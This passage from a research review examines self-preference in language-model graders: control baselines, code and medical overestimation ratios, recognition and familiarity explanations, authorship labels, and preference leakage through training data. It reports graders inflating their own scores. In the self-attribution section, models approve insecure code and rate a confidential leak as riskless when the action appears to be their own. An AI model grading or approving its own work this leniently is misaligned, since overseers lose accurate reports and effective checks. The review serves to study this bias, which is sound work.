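3. Find other models whose answers also lost to the reference answer. Put each of these in place of the grader's answer, and average the probability that the grader votes for it.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The difference is the excess: how much more often the grader backs its own wrong answer than someone else's wrong answer to the same question. Roytburg and colleagues average it over questions and use a paired t-test to check whether it is above zero. They applied the method to 16 models and 37,448 pairs of responses, rebuilding the experiments of four earlier studies, including both of those above. The table gives a selection of the results. (The column for other models' answers follows by subtraction.)

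| Benchmark | Grader | Votes for its own wrong or worse answer | Votes for other models' wrong or worse answers | Excess, in points | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | +0.5 | 56 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
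| XSUM (news summaries) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Llama-3.1-8B backed its own wrong maths answers a third of the time, but it backed other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so the cause was poor grading of hard maths rather than self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B also backed other models' wrong answers, but much less often than its own. Its result rests on only 20 cases because it failed so few problems.

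On MMLU, the excess grows with model size. It rose with each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and finally 19.3 points at 72 billion. Among the Llama models, it went from −12.6 points at 3 billion parameters to +23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. So the earlier finding that stronger models favour their own errors more still holds on this benchmark after the control, although the effect is much smaller than in the raw rates.

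### How much self-preference remains

The paper gives incompatible meanings to its headline figure of 89.6%. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier results remain statistically significant and cover 89.6% of total self-preference, which would make most of the bias real. According to the introduction, poor grading accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and the conclusion accordingly gives the remainder as 10.4%. In a lay summary for the conference site, Roytburg and colleagues instead write that 89.6% of reported instances show no true self-preference.

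The detailed results support the introduction and conclusion. The main table lists the percentage by which the baseline lowers a grader's raw rate in each row. The plain average of these reductions, excluding the four rows on news summaries, is 89.6%. The abstract's reading doesn't fit the same table, because the 28 of 54 rows with a significant excess account for only about 54% of the summed raw self-preference rates. The lay summary doesn't fit either, since the other 26 rows are just under half of the total.

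The 10.4% average can include reductions of more than 100%, which offset graders that kept much of their bias. Llama-3.2-3B's rate on MMLU, for example, fell from 18.7% to an excess of −12.6 points, which counts as a reduction of 167%. Dividing the sum of the excesses by the sum of the raw rates over the same 50 rows leaves 12%. Among the 28 rows with a significant excess, about 24% remains. "A tenth" is therefore a fair summary for all these models together, but too low for the graders that favour themselves. Gemma-2-9B, for example, kept more than half of its raw rate on AlpacaEval.

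The mixture also consists mainly of older, smaller models. Apart from one Llama 4 model, the graders come from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 generations, and most of the open-weight ones have no more than 32 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they gave verdicts without any reasoning. Since the excess tended to grow with model size, the average may understate the problem in current graders. The medical study by Ansari and colleagues tested much newer graders and found that all eight favoured their own answers, but it had no answer key.

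### Whether the substitute answers are a fair match

Two wrong answers to the same question can differ in how wrong they are. A strong model might make one slip in the last line of a solution, while a weaker model misreads the problem. The weaker model's error would then be easier for a grader to reject, so if the strong model graded both answers, the difference would look like self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only the two models closest to the grader in overall accuracy. They regard the results as consistent with their main findings, but the largest effects shrank. Averaged over maths, MMLU and code, the excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9 (standard error 3.9) for Qwen2.5-32B, from 12.8 to 7.9 (standard error 3.8) for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. Only Qwen2.5-72B remained about two standard errors above zero. Some of the excess in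 strong graders probably comes from the subtlety of their mistakes.

The mismatch can also make the excess negative. GPT-4's large negative excess on news summaries came from comparisons with summaries by Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all newer models. Their summaries and GPT-4's had all lost to the same reference, but theirs may still have been better, in which case a fair grader would prefer them.

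Own-answer leakage also complicates the comparison, because different models often make the same mistakes. Subtracting the baseline removes most of this leakage as if it were poor grading. That is reasonable for testing whether authorship matters, but the leakage still makes a benchmark's scores wrong.

Another check by Roytburg and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They kept only the substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the grader, so the two responses differed only in reasoning and wording. Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight graders did not favour their own. Something other than the final answer therefore led some of the largest models in the set to vote for their own responses.

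### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues showed that self-preference persists in rubric grading even when a program can check the criteria. They used 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as "no commas" (IFEval) and 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests (LiveCodeBench). They turned each instruction or test into a yes-or-no criterion and used a program to determine the correct verdict. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded one another's responses and their own.

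The measure starts from the criteria that a response fails. The overestimation rate is the share of these that the grader wrongly marks as met. Dividing the rate for the grader's own responses by its average rate for models from other families gives the overestimation ratio:

ratio = (own failures marked as met) / (unrelated models' failures marked as met).

A grader that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1. On code, 10 of the 12 graders had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. The table gives the rates used to calculate some of the ratios.

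| Grader | Own failed tests marked as passed | Other families' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | +36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | +16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | +13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | +15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | +19.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1.3 |

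GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed their own failures equally often, but GPT-5's ratio is 12 times as high because it almost never wrongly passed other models' failures. A ratio can become very large when its denominator is close to zero, and it doesn't measure the number of errors. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests and wrongly passed itself on 128 of those 337. These errors would add about 2.3 percentage points to its benchmark score, which could change a close ranking but is a far smaller distortion than "20 times" suggests.

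The difference of 36 points is still the largest in the study. One possible explanation is that GPT-5's failures are harder to spot, since it fails mainly on difficult problems. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 graders had judged them. In the two hardest of the four main groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. Among the programs easiest to judge, which included roughly a fifth of GPT-5's failures, it wrongly passed none of its own. GPT-5 seems to be lenient toward its own programs only when the correct verdict is hard to see.

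Comparing only tests that GPT-5 and one other model both failed comes closer to the evaluator quality baseline. On those tests, the ratio was 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B and 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both figures come from fewer than 250 tests and have wide intervals (3.1 to 12.8 for the Claude comparison), but neither is near 1, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect.

Own-answer leakage might explain more of it. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem, it will write a program based on that misinterpretation and then judge the program by it. Claude's program may fail the same test for a different reason, one that GPT-5 can detect. Matching programs on the failed test doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't ensure that they fail for the same reason.

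The results were much weaker on IFEval, which tests simple instructions. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 came from 7 wrong verdicts on 32 failed criteria, and its interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53.

### Medical criteria without a key

Many HealthBench criteria call for judgment, and Pombal and colleagues had no program to check the grades, so they used the majority vote of five large models from different families as the reference. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, they found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10.9 points out of 100 relative to this reference.

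That maximum belongs to Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate of the 12 graders on this benchmark. Four unrelated graders also overrated its responses, by 3 to 5 points, so part of the shift reflects errors that weaker graders share. GPT-5's shift of 4.6 points in its own favour is more relevant to a serious benchmark. The two Claude graders also scored GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so about 3 points of its shift appear only when GPT-5 grades itself.

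GPT-5's overestimation ratio on HealthBench was 1.54. The ratio was still between 1.30 and 1.46 when GPT-5 was compared with models of similar ability, using only criteria that both models had failed. Removing the OpenAI model from the reference panel raised the original ratio to 1.67, so 1.54 was probably an underestimate of the bias. But Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout were stricter with their own failures, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, so not every grader favoured itself.

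Self-preference was also stronger on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health, and on criteria that deduct points when a response meets them. The estimate for communication is very imprecise, so the ranking of these topics is uncertain.

### Where the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because Roytburg and colleagues report a difference between two rates, while Pombal and colleagues report a ratio. Expressed as ratios, the excesses of Qwen2.5-72B on maths and Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU are both about 1.6, close to the 1.7 and 1.8 for the Claude models on code. The two studies therefore agree better than "only 10.4% remains" and "20 times more likely" suggest. The two OpenAI models are the outliers on code, and the evaluator quality baseline has not been applied to any grader of their generation.

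The grading format also differs. Pombal and colleagues compared formats directly on IFEval and found clearly stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading or direct scoring. They suggest that a grader may identify its own text more easily when another model's is next to it. GPT-5's results on code are more striking because they arose in one of the less susceptible formats.

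Two studies disagree on whether graders back their own wrong answers less often when they reason step by step before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that they do. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, the rate fell from 59.5% to 27.0%. Roytburg and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found that the rate rose from 35.7% to 45.9%. Its excess over the rate for other models' wrong answers also rose, from −2.8 to +18.4 points. Roytburg and colleagues' runs covered 122 cases with reasoning but only 28 without, so the two sets may not be comparable.

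They conclude that reasoning is an unreliable remedy, but the results in their table are more favorable than that. Across five graders and three benchmarks, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU. Four of the five raw rates on MMLU rose, so those graders became easier to fool in general but less partial to themselves.

Pombal and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on IFEval and found that more reasoning did not reduce the ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate at every setting above its default, rising from 84% to about 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to around 1.6. This can happen if reasoning corrects more of the grader's errors on other models' responses than on its own, so that the remaining errors favour the grader more.

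A 2026 experiment looked for self-preference in revision instead of grading and did not find it. A model wrote a draft that broke an IFEval instruction, and the official checker confirmed that the draft broke it and that a proposed edit would fix it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either in the conversation where it had written the draft or as a fresh reader. In 85 comparisons across four model families, models rejected good edits at about the same rate in both roles, with a gap of 5.1 points and an interval that included zero.

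This conflicts less with the grading studies than it seems to. The experiment was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points, and most of the excesses that Roytburg and colleagues measured were smaller than that. It also tested a different task. The author in this experiment has its own draft in the conversation and decides whether to change it, whereas a grader usually sees its own text with no record of having written it and decides how much credit to give.

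## Experiments on why graders favour their own text

Researchers have offered two explanations for why graders prefer their own answers even in blind tests, where nothing in the prompt identifies the author. Under the recognition explanation, the model recognises its own text and prefers it for that reason. Under the familiarity explanation, the model prefers text that it can easily predict, and its own text is especially easy to predict. A third explanation, attribution, applies when the prompt contains a cue about authorship, such as a label or the text's place in the conversation. On this account, a model rates work more highly when the prompt marks the work as the model's own, whoever produced it.

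The explanations call for different precautions. If graders favour text because they recognise it as their own, disguising the author would help. If they favour text because it is familiar, they would also favour other models that write like them, so removing the grader's own answers from a test wouldn't be enough. If they favour text because it is attributed to them, the problem is in the prompt, which makes it the easiest to fix.

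### Training models to recognise themselves

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models recognise and prefer their own news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM (single-sentence summaries) and CNN/DailyMail (short lists of highlights). The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model. They asked in one prompt which summary it had written, and in another which it preferred. The score for each question is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

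Only GPT-4 recognised its own summaries well without extra training. It picked them out with 73.5% accuracy when each was shown alongside another summary, but when it saw one summary at a time, it almost always said it had not written it, even when it had. GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries more strongly than the other models did, with scores of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN.

GPT-4 differed from the other two models in many ways besides recognition, so the researchers tried to change recognition directly. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, then tested them on the other 500. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, and others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5.

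| Extra training for GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own summary, XSUM articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Own summary, CNN articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Longer summary, CNN articles | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| More vowels, CNN articles | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
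| More readable, CNN articles | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

Recognition training raised the model's recognition and preference scores almost together, even on the collection it hadn't trained on. The control copies' scores fell on the same straight line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that the training procedure did not create the link between recognition and preference.

The control rows suggest a simpler explanation, though. After learning to pick the longer CNN summary, GPT-3.5 scored 0.169 when asked which summary it had written and 0.188 when asked which it preferred. It probably kept picking the longer summary whatever the question, since the prompts had nearly the same wording and all required "1" or "2" as the answer. If training on length affects the answers to both questions, training on recognition could too. The two scores would then rise together even if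 recognising a text did not make a model prefer it.

Causation might also run the other way, with a model identifying whichever summary it prefers as its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that the training had simply improved the model's summaries. Graders gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, which rules out better writing as the cause. However, a grader could still answer the authorship question by picking the text it prefers.

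The Llama 2 results are harder to use. One copy, which had learned only to answer "1", scored 0.949 for recognition on CNN, although about 98% of its verdicts changed when the order of the summaries changed. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and say that proof would require tools that didn't yet exist for tracing cause and effect inside a language model.

The original experiment also had no independent measure of which summary was better. Roytburg and colleagues later checked this and found no excess self-preference for GPT-4 on XSUM, although they compared GPT-4's summaries with those of newer models. Some of the preference in the original experiment may therefore have been for summaries that were better.

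Results from newer graders add support for recognition as an explanation for self-preference. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight models whether they had written each output, then split each model's own outputs by its answer. On programming problems, which have an answer key, the overestimation ratio was 1.88 for programs that the grader recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not, so graders were lenient only towards programs they recognised. The gap is large, but the study did not manipulate recognition, and a neat, plausible program might lead a grader both to claim it and to pass it.

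### Text that is easy to predict

Perplexity is the usual measure of how familiar a text is to a model. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in light of the tokens before it. For a response of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. If it gave every token one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. A model usually finds its own text less surprising than other text, because it chose words to which it had given a high probability.

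Wataoka and colleagues looked for an effect of perplexity in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two responses and a human vote. They first measured self-preference as the difference between two rates of agreement with the voters. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when voters preferred its own response and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival response. This difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight graders.

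For each pair of responses, they then calculated how much more surprising one was to the grader than the other, as measured by perplexity. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference and compared the grader's win rates with the voters' win rates in each bin. If graders favoured low-perplexity responses only because those responses tended to be better, their win rates should have followed the voters'. Instead, four of the six graders in this test favoured low-perplexity responses more than the voters did.

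Next, Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs that included the grader's own response from those that didn't. For the same four graders, the win rates at a given difference in perplexity were about the same in both groups. They conclude that graders favour familiar text whoever wrote it, and that self-preference is a by-product of this.

The evidence for that conclusion has gaps. The experiment left out GPT-4, the grader with the strongest self-preference, and GPT-3.5, because OpenAI did not provide perplexities for them. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured low-perplexity text more than the human voters did. But the Arena data had no human votes on these models' own responses, so the researchers couldn't test whether authorship mattered.

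Another awkward case is oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four graders that fit the pattern. It favoured familiar text more than the voters did, and its own responses were more familiar to it than other models' responses. If familiarity explained self-preference, it should have favoured itself, but its self-preference score was slightly negative. Perplexity alone therefore doesn't predict the result, though familiarity might still have helped its responses without outweighing something else that counted against them.

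All of this evidence is correlational, and so is the more recent finding from the four-family panel, where adding the grader's likelihood for each response cut the same-family coefficient by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of the preference that familiarity causes, because whatever makes text from a same-family model easy to predict might also make the grader rate it highly. They say a direct test would change how predictable a response is while holding its quality fixed.

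Pombal and colleagues tried to control for familiarity by comparing outputs in the same quarter of a grader's perplexity range. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, the overestimation ratio was still 1.48 on code, so graders were more lenient towards their own programs than towards others of about the same perplexity. But the match is coarse. A grader's own outputs rarely fell outside the lowest quarter, and they may have clustered at its bottom end.

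The corresponding ratio on HealthBench was 1.03, but this gives little support to the familiarity explanation. The nine graders' ratios there already averaged about 1 before any matching, so there was almost no self-preference to explain.

Recognition and familiarity may also be the same process, since a model could identify its own text by how predictable it is. Panickssery and colleagues argue similarly that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, then wordiness is part of how recognition works rather than a rival explanation. Rewording a text to hide its author wouldn't separate recognition from familiarity, because it changes both the text's perplexity and the clues to its origin.

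Familiarity explains a grader's preference for text from its own model family more easily than recognition does. A sibling model's text can be highly predictable to a grader that didn't write it, but for recognition to explain the preference, the grader would have to mistake that text for its own. Such mistakes are possible, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify summaries they hadn't written as their own in Panickssery and colleagues' tests.

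### Removing the writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose story material instead of writing it, so that wording could not identify the author. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and styles. Each model chose the 20 most useful sentences for one story and did this 30 times, which produced 300 selections in total.

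The selections themselves still carried some information about which model had made them. A simple classifier, which assigned each selection to a model based on the most similar selections, was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy varied widely between models. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only 3 of Mistral Large 3's.

In the blind part of the experiment, every model scored every selection three times, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 lower. These are row comparisons, so a model's higher scores for its own selections may be deserved if it selects well. Most of the other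 graders also gave Kimi and GPT-5.5 high scores.

To correct for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = β₀ + β_S·[own selection] + grader + selector + selection + error.

The grader term accounts for strictness, the selector term for the general quality of a model's choices, and the selection term for the quality of a particular set of 20. β_S measures the remaining bonus for a grader's own selections. It was +0.181 with all ten graders, but fell to +0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

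These two were excluded because they barely distinguished between selections, putting at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. Graders like this can distort β_S. Suppose a grader gives nearly everything a 6, and the other graders rate its own selections poorly. The model then predicts a low score for those selections, and the gap between that prediction and the 6 is counted as self-preference.

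Another analysis kept all ten graders but let the bonus vary between them. The average bonus was again 0.181, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44, which is compatible with either no average preference or a sizeable one. The bonus had a standard deviation of 0.41 between graders. The experiment therefore found no consistent self-preference, but some graders could still have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

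Chae and colleagues regard the blind result as evidence against familiarity, because each model should find its own characteristic choices familiar. But Wataoka and colleagues use familiarity to mean familiar wording, and here all the sentences came from elsewhere and appeared in shuffled order. The experiment removed most of what could have made a model's own work easy to predict, and the preference largely disappeared, as would be expected if familiarity caused it. The result is also compatible with the recognition explanation, since the choices may have offered too few clues for a model to recognise its own work. It does count against the idea that a grader favours its own work because it shares the taste behind it.

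### Labelling the same work "your own"

Chae and colleagues then added labels naming the source of each selection. For each grader, they made 40 pairs, each matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. The grader scored every selection again under both labels, "another language model" and the grader itself, so half the labels were false. The experiment included 4,800 evaluations in all.

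The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The true source made almost no difference (+0.02), and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label.

Compared with the blind scores, six graders gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the changes were +0.30 and −0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised the scores of selections labelled as its own (+0.28), while GPT-5.5 mostly lowered the scores of the others (−0.34). The split between bonus and penalty is less certain than the gap between the labels, because only the labelled prompts opened with a sentence about the selection and its purpose, and that sentence could have shifted scores by itself.

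The effect was weaker in a second experiment, which used a task closer to ordinary work. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the graders, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It had no clear effect on expected effectiveness, and it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The graders therefore treated proposals with that label as bolder and slightly less practical, rather than scoring them higher on every measure.

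### Moving an action into the grader's own turn

A conversation can also imply authorship without a label. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each assigned to the user or the assistant, and text in an assistant turn appears to be the model's own earlier output. When a developer asks a coding agent to review a change that the agent wrote earlier in the conversation, the code is already in an assistant turn.

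In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the placement of code in a conversation affects the grade a model gives it. In the baseline format, the model rated code shown in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the same code appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the code and rated it in a single response. They tested ten models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, though not every model in every format.

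For one test, they used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems whose test suites show whether a proposed fix works. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that rates at random scores 0.5.

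When models rated their own fixes, they put about 1 in 100 pairs of working and broken fixes in the wrong order in the baseline format, 8 in 100 in the previous-turn format and 11 in 100 in the same-turn format (scores of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89). The extra errors arose mainly because ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones.

The same model rated the same code in the first two formats, so its familiarity with the code can't explain the drop by itself. Own-answer leakage can't either, since a mistaken idea of the correct fix would affect both ratings. Grading in a fresh conversation may still show self-preference, despite the baseline score of 0.99. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a grader could add two points to every fix it had written and keep the same score.

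When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the fixes as Claude's own. In this test, the large effect therefore required both the assistant turn and code that the grader had written itself. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model somehow recognises its own answer, which would make recognition part of the explanation again, in a different form. They warn that a developer who tests a self-checking agent on stored examples from other models won't see the problem.

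The effect also influenced safety decisions. In one set of problems, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure changes, and kept the cases where the model had followed them. A model was five times as likely, in one comparison, to approve such a change when the format implied that it was the author. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

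Seven of the ten models showed the opposite bias on average with essays they hadn't written, judging an essay more harmful when it appeared to be theirs. Gemma 3 27B shifted by 2.42 points in that direction. The datasets were also simple, and Khullar and colleagues did not study the long sessions in which coding agents often work. In the small revision experiment described earlier, models also judged edits to drafts in their own conversations, and there was no clear effect.

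This bias shouldn't affect the many benchmark graders that see a response in the user's turn of a new conversation, but it matters for agents that approve their own actions. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action to a new conversation before asking for a rating, which is somewhat less convenient and means the model has to process some text again instead of reusing its earlier processing.

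### Why labels matter in some experiments and not in others

In the baseline format, Khullar and colleagues also tried telling graders that a piece of insecure code was the grader's own work, telling them that it came from another model, or saying nothing about who wrote it. Each grader's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across the three conditions. This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues, whose labels shifted scores for all ten graders. The table shows these results alongside two others, including a label test from Panickssery and colleagues.

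| Experiment | Task | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Scoring story selections, 1–7 | Own or another model's, true or false | "Own" label adds 0.43 |
| Chae and colleagues | Scoring research proposals, 1–10 | Own or another model's, true or false | "Own" label adds 0.20 overall |
| Khullar and colleagues | Rating the risk of insecure code, 0–10 | Own, another model's or none | Typically under 0.5 |
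| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4 choosing between news summaries | Source of each summary, correct or swapped | Swapping cuts preference for its own text from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, and from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN |
| Ansari and colleagues | Ranking eight medical answers | Correct model names | Self-preference falls by 0.09 places |

The results conflict partly because the two studies judged the effect by different standards. Chae and colleagues tested whether it differed from zero, with thousands of evaluations to help them detect a small effect. Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of a statement with the much larger effect of moving the code. The label's effect was about 7% of the scale for story selections and 2% for proposals, while half a point out of ten is 5%. An effect the size of the one on proposals could easily fit within the differences that Khullar and colleagues treat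 as negligible, but one the size of the effect on story selections would stand out.

In both studies, the grader scored one item at a time, and the work was labelled in the prompt as the grader's own or another model's, without naming either. The grading format and wording therefore don't explain the rest of the difference in results. But the studies had no grader in common, and Chae and colleagues' models were mostly newer. The tasks also differed. A grader can find an insecure line of code, but nothing in a list of story elements settles how original it is, so a grader may rely more on the label when it has little other evidence.

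Other results give this explanation some support. Labels mattered less for research proposals than for story selections, and within the proposals they had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. GPT-4's choices followed the labels on XSUM, where its preference for its own summaries was moderate, but the labels mostly had little effect on CNN, where its preference was already strong. GPT-3.5's results fit less well. It had no preference for its own summaries on CNN, yet swapping the labels only moved its score from 0.46 to 0.40. Using the same graders and labels on both code and stories would test the explanation better.

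The medical study by Ansari and colleagues differs in more ways, and its slightly negative result may not conflict with the others. Its labels were always correct, so they mostly confirmed what the graders could already infer from the text. It also measured the effect in ranks, and Claude Opus 5 already ranked its own answers first almost every time, so a label could hardly raise them. Every grader saw the names. If the names led outside graders to rank a well-known model's answers higher, that model's measured self-preference would shrink even if it ranked its own answers as before.

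Unlike the words "your own", a model's name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial graders scored blog posts under true and false model names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down. Names also test self-preference only if the grader recognises the name as its own. A recent model may not have learned its version name from its training data, in which case it would treat "gpt-5.6-sol" like any other model's name.

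## Experiments on leakage through training data

A grader can favour an unfamiliar model if that model was trained on the grader's outputs. Developers can easily create this situation, because the strongest available model is an obvious choice both for writing training examples and for grading the trained model's outputs.

To measure this effect, called preference leakage, Li and colleagues distinguish three roles: the data generator, which writes the training examples; the student, which learns from them; and the grader, which scores the student.

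### Measuring leakage between two graders

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both generators and graders. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the versions that had only been pretrained, since the chat versions might already have learned from other models' text. The trained copies, called students, answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the graders compared the students' answers in pairs.

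Let W(i, j) be the win rate that grader j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i) be the average of the two graders' win rates for that student. The preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)].

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's student 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as grader and 36.8% with Gemini as grader. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time with Gemini as grader and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The mean of these two differences is 18.4%.

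Without ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so the two halves of the formula always have the same numerator and are not separate evidence. For students of similar strength, the score is close to the gap between the two graders, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points. A high score means that each grader favors its own student more than the other grader does, but it doesn't show whether one or both are biased. It also doesn't measure any bias that the two graders share.

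The table gives the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later.

| Pair of generators and graders | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
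| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair with Gemini shows leakage, and the two pairs without leakage both include Llama. A check against human verdicts fits this pattern. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and Gemini favoured its own students the most relative to the annotators' verdicts, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

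The exact figures are less stable than the pattern. Three repeated runs gave nearly identical scores, but rewording the grading prompt raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. The Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini is 13.1% in the main results but 7.4% in the significance test.

Evidence from public rankings is weak. AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 model as grader, ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT text, an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did. It also ranked the grader itself one place higher than the voters did. With 41 models in the comparison, shifts this small could easily be due to chance.

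### What makes the leakage larger or smaller

Li and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the data generator and the grader | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the grader's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had trained on the grader's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
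| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the grader's text wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. The student was not trained on any of the grader's text directly, yet the leakage was almost as large as with direct training. A check that covers only one step back in a model's training history would miss this leakage.

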